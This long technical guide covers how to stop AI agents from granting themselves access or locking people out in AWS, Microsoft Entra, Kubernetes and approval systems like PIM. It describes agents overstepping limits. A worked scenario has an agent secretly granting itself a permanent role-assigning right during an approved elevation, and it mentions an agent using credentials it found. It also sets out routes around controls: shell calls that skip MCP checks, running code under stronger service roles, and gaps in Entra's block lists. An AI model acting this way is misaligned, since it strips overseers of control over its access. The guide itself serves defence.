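The refusal of the uncapped role follows an example in the AWS guide, in which an administrator lets a colleague create users only if they carry a certain boundary. When the colleague forgets the boundary, AWS rejects the request, and he adds it. An agent that gets an error message can correct itself in the same way, so the rule need not stop legitimate work. In a separate post about developers rather than agents, AWS calls this kind of delegation the predominant use of boundaries.

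In María's example, AWS warns that she is in effect trusting Zhang with storage he cannot use himself, because he can create a user who has access to it. Similarly, the shop agent's identity-based policy might be much narrower than AgentBoundary, but the agent can create a role with any of the rights in the boundary and run an application under that role. The ceiling C in the exact rule is therefore the whole boundary. Whoever writes the boundary should include only rights they would be willing to give the agent directly.

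Anyone adapting María's policy for an agent should also correct a gap in it. The policy lets Zhang put the boundary on existing users, and nothing in that statement excludes María, so Zhang could remove most of her administrative rights by putting the boundary on her account. This may not matter between two trusted colleagues, but an agent with the same permission could lock humans out. AgentBoundary avoids the problem by letting the agent set boundaries only on roles in the `role/app/` group.

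*LeavePeopleAlone* depends on tags, and somebody will eventually create a role for a person and forget to tag it. The agent still couldn't change that role, because the boundary only allows changes to application roles. The explicit deny is a second layer of protection in case someone later widens what the boundary allows.

Neither layer prevents every lockout, since people can lose access without any change to their roles. A resource-based policy can explicitly deny a named person, which overrides whatever that person's role allows. AWS also warns against resource-based policies that deny everyone except a list of principals, because they always block any user or role that has a boundary, even one on the list. An agent tidying up a bucket's policy could accidentally lock out a whole team this way. The example prevents this by giving the agent no right to edit resource-based policies.

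### A narrower cap for each task

A boundary stays the same whatever the agent is doing, but session policies can change with each task. If the shop agent only has to find out why a server is slow, the program that fetches its credentials can request a read-only session, and the agent cannot deploy anything until it gets a new session. AWS recommends session policies for all agent credentials, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes.

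A session policy restricts an agent only if the agent cannot choose the policy itself. If nobody supplies one, AWS applies a default that adds no restriction. In the sample code from AWS's blog post, the process that runs the agent requests its own narrower credentials. This works as long as the model cannot run code in that process, but an agent with a shell there could use the broader role directly. A separate program that the agent cannot access should hold the permission to assume the role and give the agent only the restricted credentials.

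Session policies also require control over the agent's code. A company that uses an existing coding assistant, such as Kiro or Claude Code, can usually only choose which credentials the assistant gets. AWS observes that developers often give the assistant their own administrator role. The company could put a boundary on that role, but this would restrict the developer as well as the agent. It is better to give the agent its own role.

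### Separate identities for people and agents

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends that an agent have its own identity, so that logs show who acted, and that this identity have only the permissions its tasks need. Organisations often treat these two separate requirements as one. AWS recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name and the tag `PrincipalType: Agent`. The name matters because the tag does not appear in every log entry.

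Separate roles achieve little if the agent can take on a person's role when its own is too weak. AWS's advice is to block this twice. The trust policy on each human role should refuse agents, and an SCP should refuse them across the organisation, in case someone gets a trust policy wrong. Using the tags from the example, the SCP statement could be:

```json
{ "Sid": "AgentsStayOutOfHumanRoles", "Effect": "Deny",
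  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "StringEquals": {
    "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent",
    "aws:ResourceTag/PrincipalType": "Human" } } }
```

This statement works only while both tags are in place, so the agent must not be able to change either. Roles that the agent creates are a less obvious gap, because a new application role has no `Agent` tag unless somebody requires one, and the SCP does not apply without it. The organisation can require the tag when a role is created, or it can use the shared boundary, which every new role carries anyway, to deny assuming human roles.

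AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends that an agent working for a particular person act on that person's behalf, not under the person's role. The agent sends the service it calls a signed token that also names the user, and the service checks what that user may do.

The same guide ranks organisations on five levels of maturity. SCPs that keep agents out of human roles appear at the third level, but boundaries on every agent role appear only at the fourth. An organisation that stopped at the third level could therefore have agents that are kept out of human roles but have no limit on what they can grant themselves. An organisation that bans agents from changing access should introduce boundaries at least as early as the SCPs.

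Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in a post of 23 November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit the employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for less. This is a sensible maximum, but if the employee is an administrator, it still allows an agent that can rewrite every policy, so a ban on access changes has to apply separately. Madelein van der Hout, a Forrester analyst also quoted by Observer, points out that large companies run agents across several clouds and applications; AWS's caps do not apply to those outside AWS.

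A week later, AWS announced IAM for Agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that the service will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes what is probably the same launch, a preview that distinguishes agents sharing one role and lets access policies refer to each of them. The preview covers agents on AWS's Elastic Kubernetes Service and Bedrock AgentCore. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* noted on 2 December that AWS had not yet explained how the new identities relate to existing roles and policies. If they sit on top of existing roles, an agent with a broad role will keep its broad rights even though it has its own identity.

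### Condition keys for requests through MCP servers

Many agents reach AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server gives the agent a set of tools and makes the calls for it. AWS hosts several MCP servers, and one of them can call more than 15,000 AWS operations, according to an AWS post introducing controls for them. These servers pass on the credentials of whoever connected them, often a developer, so the agent acts under that person's role.

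To tell the two apart, AWS's servers add two condition keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. The key `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any request that comes through one of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the server. A company can then forbid access changes to the agent but not to the developer:

```json
{ "Sid": "NoAccessChangesThroughMCP", "Effect": "Deny",
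  "Action": "iam:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } } }
```

AWS adds the keys on its own side, so an agent cannot remove or forge them. Customers who run their own MCP servers don't get the keys. They have to change the server's code to tag each session, and then trust that nobody has altered the code.

The keys show only the route a request took, though, not who made it. Coding assistants can usually run commands in a shell on the developer's computer. A call from the shell goes directly to AWS with the developer's credentials, bypassing the MCP server. It has no MCP marking, so the deny above does not match, and AWS treats the request like any other from the developer. The same agent could therefore fail to delete a role through the MCP server but succeed from the shell. AWS acknowledges this in its blog post and advises customers to rely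 on limits on the role itself, which apply on both routes, and to consider removing shell access from agents that don't need it.

A role used only by the agent can have a stricter policy, one that allows actions only when the condition key is present instead of denying certain actions when it is. AWS uses this form in an example that limits one service's operations to one MCP server. Such a policy does not allow direct calls from a shell under that role. This would not work for a role shared with a developer, who would also lose direct access. It also would not stop an agent from using other credentials it finds on the computer, as the PocketOS agent did.

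Logs have similar gaps. CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests, classifies calls made through the managed servers as data events, which it logs only if the customer turns that on. An organisation that relied on its existing log settings could miss an access change that an agent made through MCP.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how to label calls that the MCP keys miss when agents run on laptops. Coding agents usually leave identifying details, such as a session number, in the settings of the programs they start. The company's sign-in service can read these details and issue a token stating whether a person or an agent is acting, and a new AWS feature carries that statement into CloudTrail. The method relies on agents identifying themselves, which Steele considers reasonable because they generally don't try to hide. This makes it useful for finding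 out which agent deleted a bucket, but too weak to be the only safeguard against an agent deleting one.

### What service control policies do not cover

An SCP is the strongest cap in the example because nobody inside a member account can remove it. It also restricts the account's root user, the original login with full access. A permissions boundary is an ordinary policy in the account, so any administrator there can edit it, even just to get a failed deployment working. If an SCP also protects AgentBoundary from changes, that administrator has to ask whoever runs the organisation to allow the edit.

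AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that SCPs have no effect on users or roles in the management account. An agent with a role there would be exempt from every SCP and, if its permissions allowed, could change the SCPs for everyone else. An agent should therefore have no role in the management account and no way to assume one. AWS lets the organisation delegate some central tasks to a member account, where SCPs do apply, so even an agent that helps to administer the organisation can usually work from there.

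SCPs also do not restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to work with an organisation. If an administrator of the organisation switches the SCP feature off, AWS detaches every SCP at once. Switching it back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, and somebody has to reattach the rest by hand. An alarm on that setting is an easy precaution.

A badly written SCP can also cause the lockout it is meant to prevent. A blanket deny on IAM changes would stop the agent, but it would also stop every administrator in the account from making repairs. The condition on the agent's tag avoids this. AWS recommends testing a new SCP on one or a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation, because it could lock users out of key services.

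### Rights that arrive through other services

All of these limits apply to requests that the agent makes itself. Many AWS services also run code or carry out instructions for customers, using a role that the customer has assigned. If an agent can start such a service under a role stronger than its own, or alter what an existing one does, it can act through the service, as it did through the nightly job and the on-call list. AWS checks the service's requests against the stronger role's policies and does not apply the agent's boundary. A ban on IAM actions would not stop this, because no access policy changes.

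In AWS, a principal needs the `iam:PassRole` permission to give a role to a service. In the worked example, *AssignAppRoles* lets the agent assign only application roles. If it allowed every role, the agent could run its own code as an administrator.

That permission applies only when a role is assigned to an application. After that, replacing the application's code can require only a right over the application. For example, the shop's checkout has to read the customer table, so its role cannot carry AgentBoundary. If somebody had named that application `shop-checkout`, the *Deploy* statement would let the agent replace its code, and the new code could read every customer record. The harmless first request in the table of four would then be a self-grant. The list of applications the agent may deploy therefore needs as much care as the IAM statements.

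As a defence, the organisation first lists every service that the agent can start, change or send instructions to, along with the role each service runs under. It then compares each role's rights with the agent's ceiling. If a role has more rights than the ceiling allows, the organisation can reduce them, take away the agent's control of that service, or require a person to approve each change. This procedure applies the cautious test from computer-security theory. The organisation has to repeat the comparison as new roles and services appear.

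SCPs help here if their conditions cover the service's role. A service's ordinary role is a principal in the account, so an SCP that bars everyone except named administrators from changing access will also stop the service. An SCP that applies only to principals tagged as agents will not, because the service's role lacks that tag. Conditions that trace a request's origin have the same weakness. The AWS reference on condition keys explains that `aws:CalledVia`, which lists the services that forwarded a request, is present when a service uses the caller's credentials but absent when it uses its own role.

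### Default permissions in the AgentCore starter toolkit

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a real case of this in AWS's own tools. The starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, sets up a new agent and can automatically create its role. Unit 42 found that the role's permissions covered resources across the whole account instead of only those belonging to the new agent.

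An agent with this role could read and alter the stored memories of every other AgentCore agent in the account, start any of those agents, and download any container image (a package of an application's code and files). It could also use every code interpreter, a tool in which agents run code. Interpreters have their own roles, so an agent that sends code to one acts with the interpreter's permissions. If an interpreter had a stronger role than the agent, the agent would gain the additional permissions without any policy change.

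The permissions also reinforced one another. An agent needed a hard-to-guess identifier to open another agent's memory, but in a test Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. The researchers called the combination of permissions "Agent God Mode". They were concerned with an attacker who had taken over one agent, but the role would have given a mistaken agent the same access. Like the role Kiro used at Amazon, it had more permissions than it needed from the start.

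Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS gave clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS did not dispute the description and told the researchers that the generated roles have "a flat permission structure" that conflicts with least privilege, and that nobody should use them in production. Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect such roles, but the finding on permissions is solid because AWS agreed with it. The step through a code interpreter is less certain in practice because it works only if an account contains an interpreter with a stronger role.

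AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and it recommends that customers write a narrower role for each production agent. Unit 42 reports no change to the roles the toolkit creates. The warning helps teams that read it before deploying an agent, but teams that have already moved a test agent into production have to find and replace the generated role themselves.

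## Microsoft Entra and Kubernetes: grants the system itself refuses

AWS customers have to write the limits on an agent's role themselves. Two other widely used systems reject some grants even if the customer configures nothing. Microsoft maintains lists that restrict which rights its identity service, Entra, will give to an AI agent, and administrators cannot override them. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across a group of machines, stops any principal, whether or not it is an agent, from granting rights it does not have.

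### How Entra represents an agent

Microsoft Entra ID is the identity service behind Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Each customer has its own directory there, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds accounts designed for AI agents, and it became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). It has four kinds of object:

- A blueprint is the template for one kind of agent. It holds the credentials that all agents of that kind use to sign in.
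- A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in one tenant. Administrators can consent to permissions there for all of the blueprint's agents at once.
- An agent identity is the account of one agent. It holds rights but has no credentials of its own.
- An agent user is an optional second account for services that accept only users, such as mailboxes. Each one belongs to a single agent identity.

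If the shop ran a maintenance agent in each of three countries, it would need one blueprint, one blueprint principal and three agent identities. It would add an agent user only for an agent that needed something like a mailbox.

An agent signs in by exchanging a token obtained with its blueprint's credential for one that the target service accepts. Anyone who has that credential can therefore act as any of the three shop agents. Compass Security, a security testing company, also found that a blueprint principal can always create more agent identities, even when the administration portal does not show that permission. An agent that could read its own blueprint's credential could therefore create new principals. As on AWS, a separate program should hold the credential and give the agent only tokens.

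Agents do much of their work through Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Entra and Microsoft 365. With a delegated permission, an agent acts for a signed-in user and cannot exceed that user's access. With an application permission it acts alone, often across the whole tenant. An agent identity can receive either kind directly or inherit it:

effective Graph permissions = (permissions granted directly) ∪ (permissions the blueprint lets its agents inherit ∩ permissions consented to on the blueprint principal)

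Suppose the shop's blueprint lets agents inherit any Graph permission. One of the three agents needs to read the list of groups, and an administrator consents to this on the blueprint principal. All three agents can now read the list, as can any agent later created from the blueprint. Compass points out that inherited permissions do not appear among the agent identity's own permissions, so an auditor must also check the blueprint and the blueprint principal. Semperis, which sells protection for identity systems, found that the beta version of Graph displayed inherited permissions but the standard version did not.

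Separate accounts also don't make agents' actions easy to pick out in the audit logs. Microsoft explains that the logs show an agent identity's actions as those of a service principal, the ordinary kind of account for programs, and an agent user's actions as those of a user. An investigator has to look up each account to find out whether it belongs to an agent.

### What Entra refuses to give an agent

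Microsoft Entra does not let anyone make an agent a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator. Microsoft's reason is that many powerful functions rely on the administrator being a careful human, and an unrestrained agent could delete users or change security settings. Agents also cannot hold custom roles, which customers define themselves, or join groups that are eligible to hold directory roles. Otherwise, an administrator could give an agent the forbidden rights through a custom role or a group.

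Microsoft also blocks nearly 60 Graph permissions for agents, and Graph returns an error if an administrator tries to grant one. Some of these permissions, such as reading everyone's chats, have little to do with access control, but many of the others would let an agent break one or both halves of the rule. The table shows what an agent could do with some of the blocked roles and permissions.

| Blocked for agents | Possible self-grant | Possible human lockout |
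|---|---|---|
| Global Administrator | Give itself any right in the tenant | Remove anyone's access |
| Privileged Role Administrator | Assign itself a stronger role | Take administrators' roles away |
| User Administrator | Join a group that has more access | Delete accounts or reset passwords |
| Custom roles | Hold a forbidden right under a new role name | Hold a right to remove people under a new role name |
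| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | Take over an application with more rights | Delete an application that people need for their work |
| `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` | Grant itself more permissions | Remove people's access to an application |
| `UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All` | Sign in as someone with more rights | Remove the methods people use to sign in |
| `User.EnableDisableAccount.All` | None directly | Disable people's accounts |

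A ban on self-grants alone would miss the permission in the last row, because an agent gains no rights by disabling someone's account.

Microsoft publishes a list of the more than 80 directory roles that agents may hold, so a new role should be unavailable to agents until Microsoft adds it. For Graph, it instead lists the permissions agents may not hold, so a new permission is available to them until someone at Microsoft notices the danger and blocks it. By Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the method used for roles is better.

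The ban on custom roles removes a common way to give an account exactly the rights its job requires. Microsoft concedes that an agent may need to do something that no suitable unblocked role allows, and suggests using Graph permissions in that case. Otherwise the customer may have to choose a built-in role that allows more than the agent needs.

### What the block leaves open

In a test published in June 2026, Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most permissions in a large company's software are fairly harmless, and an agent has none of them until somebody grants them. But the 944 include six Graph application permissions that Compass classes as dangerous, and these matter more than the total. One of them, `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, lets an agent change existing applications and add credentials to them, so the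 agent could act as an application with more rights than its own. Microsoft blocks `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which allows the same thing.

The other five permissions concern memberships and roles that can be temporary, which Microsoft manages through Privileged Identity Management. Three cover groups (`PrivilegedAccess`, `PrivilegedAssignmentSchedule` and `PrivilegedEligibilitySchedule`, each followed by `.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup`), and two cover directory roles (`RoleAssignmentSchedule` and `RoleEligibilitySchedule`, each followed by `.ReadWrite.Directory`). Compass confirmed that an agent identity with one of the two directory role permissions could make a user account a Global Administrator.

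An agent with such a permission could therefore hand out a role that Microsoft forbids it to hold. This breaks the exact rule, which bars the agent from enlarging anyone's rights, even if the agent never uses the other account. An administrator would have to grant the permission first, but a fixed block is meant to catch administrators' mistakes. Compass's research took about two weeks and covered a product that was still changing, so the exact counts may become outdated. The overlap between blocked and allowed permissions is a more durable finding, because a list of blocked permissions can always miss another one with much the same effect.

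The same problem occurs between roles and permissions. Microsoft blocks the Graph permission to edit all groups, but agents can still hold the Windows 365 Administrator role, which Compass notes can manage security groups. Many organisations use those groups to decide who can open a file or use an application. Agents can also hold the License Administrator role, which Microsoft describes as managing product licences for users and groups. Without touching people's accounts, an agent that wrongly removed licences could cut them off from the email or chat where they might receive requests to approve or stop an agent's action.

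For agents that run infrastructure, the largest gap is in Azure. Entra's directory roles control the tenant, while a separate set of Azure roles controls resources such as servers, databases and networks. Compass observed no restriction on the Azure roles it could assign to agent identities, including Owner, which gives full control of a resource and the right to decide who else can use it. An agent with the Owner role on the shop's production environment could give itself and others more roles there, or remove the engineers' roles, without any of the rights that Microsoft blocks.

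On Azure, as on AWS, the customer therefore has to write the ban. The built-in Contributor role is a better starting point than Owner because it allows changes to most resources but not to role assignments. Microsoft recommends even narrower roles, such as one that lets an agent read a single store of secrets. On both platforms, an agent whose role lets it run code under a more privileged identity can gain rights without assigning any.

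The block also depends on the kind of account the agent uses. Semperis explains that agents created in Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry before Agent ID existed are ordinary service principals, and Microsoft publishes instructions for moving them to the new accounts. Until a customer moves them, the restrictions on agent identities don't apply to them. The restrictions also don't apply to a coding assistant that runs under an engineer's own account, because Entra identifies only the engineer.

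### Changes since the test, and roles that approve

Compass had been able to make an agent a Security Reader, a role missing from Microsoft's list of permitted roles, and it asked Microsoft to correct the page. The list included the role soon afterward, by mid-June. This minor correction shows that Microsoft's documentation can differ from the check in Entra, so the published lists are not proof of what Entra will accept.

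The list of blocked Graph permissions did not change from January to May 2026. It included neither Compass's six permissions nor the permission to edit Conditional Access policies, which set the conditions under which people can sign in. A mistake in one of those policies can lock out a whole company. Entra might still refuse to give an agent this permission, and agents are not allowed to hold the built-in role for managing these policies. Microsoft warns that the allowed roles and permissions will change over time. A customer can check what Entra currently allows by trying to assign each of these seven permissions to an agent in an empty test tenant.

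Microsoft's log of role changes, as it stood in late November, records updates in June to AI Administrator and to the two roles for managing agent accounts, and nothing after July. The change to AI Administrator matters most because agents may hold that role. In March, Microsoft's *MC1245636* (2026) had already announced that AI Administrators could consent to permissions for apps and agents across the tenant, except for Graph application permissions, and could manage agents' credentials. *Ai Administrator* (2026), a record of edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows two additions dated 27 June, under which the role also manages the policies for admin consent requests and the full lifecycle of agent identities, blueprints and agent users.

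On paper, an agent with this role could approve permissions for other agents and perhaps for itself. The role also seems to let an agent get around the block on editing blueprints through Graph, because AI Administrators could add credentials and owners to a blueprint in Compass's tests. Semperis assigned the role to an agent user, although Microsoft marks the role as privileged and states in its documentation that agent users cannot hold privileged administrator roles. Neither Compass nor Semperis reports an agent using these powers, and Entra may have further checks that prevent it. Customers can withhold the role without waiting to find out, since few maintenance agents have any reason to hold it.

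Two more of the permitted roles are approval roles. A Customer Lockbox Access Approver decides whether Microsoft's support staff may see the customer's data, and an Organizational Messages Approver decides which messages go out to employees. An agent in the Lockbox role could give outsiders access to company records without editing any policy. Separation of duties requires a person to make that decision, but Entra does not enforce this, so the customer should assign the role only to people.

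Roles for managing agents can also exceed their stated limits. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how people with a role meant only for agent accounts could take over other service principals until Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 9 April 2026.

### The granting rule in Kubernetes

An agent in Kubernetes usually runs under a service account, the same kind of identity that any other program gets. A role lists the actions its holders may perform, and a binding gives the role to particular people or service accounts. Both can apply to a whole cluster of machines or to one namespace, a named part of the cluster. Each person or service account has the combined permissions of all its roles. Unlike an AWS policy, a role cannot explicitly deny an action.

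To keep principals that can edit roles from adding rights to their own, Kubernetes compares the contents of a new or edited role with the rights of whoever submitted it. If principal p submits role R in state s, Kubernetes accepts it only if

rights(R) ⊆ E(p, s)

where p has to hold those rights at least as widely as the role would grant them. A right in one namespace does not entitle p to create a role with that right across the cluster. Kubernetes applies the same test when p creates or edits a binding, using the rights in the role that the binding gives out.

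Suppose the shop agent works in the namespace `shop` under this role:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: shop-agent
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "update"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["roles", "rolebindings"]
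  verbs: ["get", "create", "update", "delete"]
```

The agent can update applications, read their logs, and create, edit and delete roles and bindings. A single binding gives the on-call engineers the built-in `admin` role in the same namespace. Kubernetes would treat the agent's requests as follows.

| The agent tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create a role for reading logs and bind it to a test account | Accepted | The agent can read logs itself |
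| Add the right to read passwords and keys to its own role | Refused | The agent lacks that right |
| Bind the `admin` role to itself | Refused | The role contains rights the agent lacks |
| Edit the on-call binding to remove one engineer | Refused | An edited binding has to pass the test for the whole `admin` role |
| Delete the on-call binding | Accepted | Kubernetes does not apply the test to deletions |

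The last two results show that the rule has little to do with preventing lockout. The agent cannot remove one engineer by editing the binding, but only because Kubernetes treats saving an edited binding as granting the role again. It can remove the whole team by deleting the binding, which requires only the ordinary right to delete bindings. It could also empty a custom role that people rely on, because an empty role contains no rights that the agent lacks.

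A customer can prevent this by giving the agent no right to edit or delete roles and bindings. If the agent has to manage some of them, the customer can grant the engineers' access through a cluster-level binding, which an agent with rights in a single namespace cannot alter. The customer can also have Kubernetes check each request and reject the agent's requests to delete a binding that names a person.

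### What the rule guarantees, and its exceptions

Because each grant can only pass on rights that the granting principal already has, the rule limits every later state as well as the next action. Let A be a group of agents, including any accounts they create. As long as they gain rights only through grants to one another under this rule, in every state s that they can reach from s₀,

combined rights of A in state s ⊆ combined rights of A in state s₀

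For one way of gaining rights, this answers the question that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed to be undecidable in general. An agent acting alone can never exceed the rights it started with, but several agents can pool theirs. If one may read passwords, another may deploy code, and both may create roles and bindings, either could end up with both rights. The ceiling C for each agent should therefore be what the organisation would accept for all of them together.

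The guarantee has several exceptions, most of them deliberate:

- The `escalate` right lets a principal put rights it lacks into a role.
- The `bind` right lets it give out a role whose rights it lacks. An administrator can limit this to named roles, for example so that an agent can give new test accounts one harmless role.
- The `impersonate` right lets it act as another user, group or service account.
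- Members of the built-in group `system:masters` have unlimited access, and the rule does not restrict them.

Wildcards make it easy to grant `escalate` and `bind` by accident, because a role that allows every action on roles and bindings includes both.

The granting rule also does not apply to running programs, because this does not create or change a role or binding. Anyone who can start or update an application in a namespace can usually choose which of the namespace's service accounts it runs under, and Kubernetes does not compare that account's rights with their own. The shop agent is allowed to update applications, so if a backup program in `shop` has a service account that can read every password, the agent can run its own code under that account and read them too. AWS, by contrast, requires the `iam:PassRole` permission for the equivalent step.

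The built-in Kubernetes `edit` role does not let its holder view or change roles and bindings, but it does let the holder run programs under any service account in the namespace. An agent with this role could therefore change access policy through any of those accounts that has permission to do so. The usual defence is to put programs with stronger service accounts in namespaces where the agent has no rights.

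### A list of forbidden rights compared with a rule about granting

Microsoft's lists stop an administrator from making an agent a Global Administrator, even by accident. The Kubernetes rule limits what the agent itself can grant, but it doesn't stop an administrator from binding the agent to `cluster-admin`, the role with every right in the cluster. The agent could then grant any right to anyone. The rule would therefore not help in a case like Amazon's, where Kiro's operator had too broad a role from the start. Microsoft's lists would help there only if they covered the excessive right, and they cover no rights over Azure resources.

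A general rule works better when permissions change. When a company adds a new kind of resource to its cluster, the comparison covers the new rights immediately, because it tests only whether the principal has them. Nobody has to decide in advance which rights are dangerous, so there is less room for misjudgment. Microsoft, by contrast, has to judge each new Graph permission, and it can block one but allow its near-equivalent, as `Application.ReadUpdate.All` shows.

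Microsoft's list is better suited to preventing lockout than a rule about granting permissions. Such a rule cannot forbid disabling an account, because that grants nobody anything, but Microsoft could add the permission to its list. In principle, a system could have a general rule against lockout that refuses any change by an agent that leaves a named person with fewer rights than before. It would have to work out those people's effective permissions before and after every change, including a deletion. Kubernetes has no such check by default, and Microsoft's lists only approximate one by withholding particular permissions.

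A customer can combine the two approaches where the platform allows it. In Kubernetes, the customer gives the agent a narrow role at the start, withholds `escalate`, `bind` and `impersonate`, and adds a check that protects the engineers' bindings from deletion. The granting rule then keeps the agent from expanding its role through Kubernetes itself, as long as no service account available in the namespaces where it can run programs has more permissions than the agent.

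## Temporary privileges approved by a person

An agent with a narrow role gets stuck when a job needs a right that the role lacks. An administrator can widen the role, but the agent keeps the extra right after the job is done. Just-in-time elevation avoids this by granting a stronger right on request, for a short time, often after a person approves. In July 2026 Microsoft recommended it for AI agents, so that an agent keeps a minimal role, receives more rights only while a task requires them, and then returns to the minimum automatically. Microsoft also advised requiring an extra approval for high-impact actions, including privilege changes. This is weaker than barring agents from changing access, because an agent can still do so once someone approves.

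### One elevation, minute by minute

Microsoft's system for temporary roles, Privileged Identity Management (PIM), distinguishes active assignments, which a principal can use at any time, from eligible ones, which the principal must activate first. To activate a role, the principal may have to prove its identity, give a reason or wait for approval. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* still restricted eligible assignments to users, because programs could not perform the activation steps. By early December, Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* described a preview in which agents can hold and activate eligible roles on Azure resources, with an E7 licence for each agent.

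Suppose the shop's administrators make the maintenance agent eligible for the Owner role on the production environment. They require approval and name two engineers as approvers. At 02:00, a deployment fails because a new application has no access to its storage, and fixing this requires permission to assign roles.

At 02:01 the agent asks PIM to activate Owner for 30 minutes. The request includes the role, the resources and a reason. PIM emails both engineers a link. The agent's rights have not changed yet, and if nobody responds within 24 hours, the agent has to file a new request. At 02:10 one of the engineers enters a justification and approves. Microsoft explains that the first response decides the request, and PIM notifies the other engineer. Within seconds PIM adds an active assignment, and the agent gives the application access to its storage. The 30 minutes end at 02:40, and PIM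 removes the assignment within seconds.

Administrators can look up the request and the approval afterwards. Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* includes a sample record from a similar system. A user asks at 01:17 for storage rights to rename a file, and a colleague approves just under five minutes later, giving a reason. A record like this shows why someone held a right, but to find out what they did with it, an investigator has to search the platform's ordinary logs and match entries to the record by identity and time.

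Approval is optional in PIM. If the administrators don't require it, the agent can activate the role at any time, and expiry achieves little because the agent can activate the role again. An auditor should therefore treat every role that an agent can activate without approval as part of that agent's effective permissions.

### Who can request and who can approve

An agent can make requests through Privileged Identity Management (PIM), at least for Azure roles in the preview. It can also request an access package, which bundles group memberships, directory roles and permissions. Customers can require one to three stages of approval for a package and set an end date. Shortly before that date, Entra notifies the agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. Entra's older workflow for asking an administrator to consent to a permission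 does not work properly for agents, so Microsoft tells users to contact an administrator directly. Customers whose users do this should keep a separate record of who asked and why.

PIM does not let approvers approve their own requests or let service principals approve any requests. Microsoft states both rules for directory roles and, in *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*, for groups. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), PIM also refuses self-approval for Azure roles through the Azure management interface. The ban on service principals probably applies to Azure roles too.

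An agent identity is a kind of service principal, so it should be unable to approve requests. But the approval rules do not mention agent users, which Entra treats as user accounts, so customers should keep them out of every approver group. An agent running in an engineer's own session is harder to exclude. PIM accepts approvals from programs as well as from its web page, so an agent that can use the engineer's credentials might be able to approve as the engineer. People who approve requests should do so from a session that no agent can reach.

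Google Cloud's equivalent is Privileged Access Manager. An administrator creates an entitlement, which lists who may ask for certain roles, for how long, and who must approve. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, agents may both request and approve grants. The overview recommends agents and service accounts as approvers that check a request against a ticket, "thereby eliminating slow manual checks". Agents can approve only if an administrator turns on a setting, which Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* lists as off by default. Projects inherit the setting from the organisation unless somebody overrides it, so turning it on for the organisation can allow agents to approve grants in all its projects.

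AWS advises customers to grant elevated permissions through its Identity Center or through a request workflow they build on Lambda, and to revoke the permissions automatically when the operation finishes or the session ends. It has no fixed rule about who approves requests. In a workflow that the customer builds, the customer's code decides who can approve, so that code also needs protection from the agent. If somebody had named the workflow `shop-approvals`, the shop agent could have rewritten the check on its own requests, because it had the right to deploy `shop-` applications.

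| | Microsoft PIM | Google Cloud | AWS, custom workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent request? | Yes, for Azure roles, in preview | Yes | If the customer allows it |
| Can an agent approve? | Not as a service principal; the rules do not mention agent users | Yes, if an administrator turns this on | If the customer allows it |
| Does the system block self-approval? | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer's code does |
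| Can an administrator waive approval? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many people must approve? | One | One or more, in up to two stages | The customer decides |
| Longest grant | 24 hours for directory roles | 7 days | The customer decides |

The seven-day limit comes from Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, which also lets administrators "Activate access without approvals". An agent's entitlement should allow access for much less than seven days and require approval.

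### What expiry does not undo

PIM removes only the assignment it added. If the temporary role includes the right to change access, the agent can make changes that remain after the role expires. Suppose that on the same night, after fixing the storage problem, the agent tries to save everyone trouble next time.

| Time | What happens | Agent's temporary rights | Agent's permanent rights |
|---|---|---|---|
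| 02:10 | PIM activates Owner for 30 minutes | Owner | Deploy applications |
| 02:13 | The agent gives the new application access to its storage | Owner | Deploy applications |
| 02:16 | The agent creates a role, `deploy-repair`, that can assign other roles, and gives it to itself with no end date | Owner | Deploy applications, assign roles |
| 02:40 | PIM removes Owner | None | Deploy applications, assign roles |
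| 02:00 the next night | Another deployment fails, and the agent changes access without asking anyone | None | Deploy applications, assign roles |

The agent now has a permanent right that nobody decided to give it, even though the approval system worked correctly. An engineer approved the request, the window closed on time, and the log shows an elevation of exactly 30 minutes.

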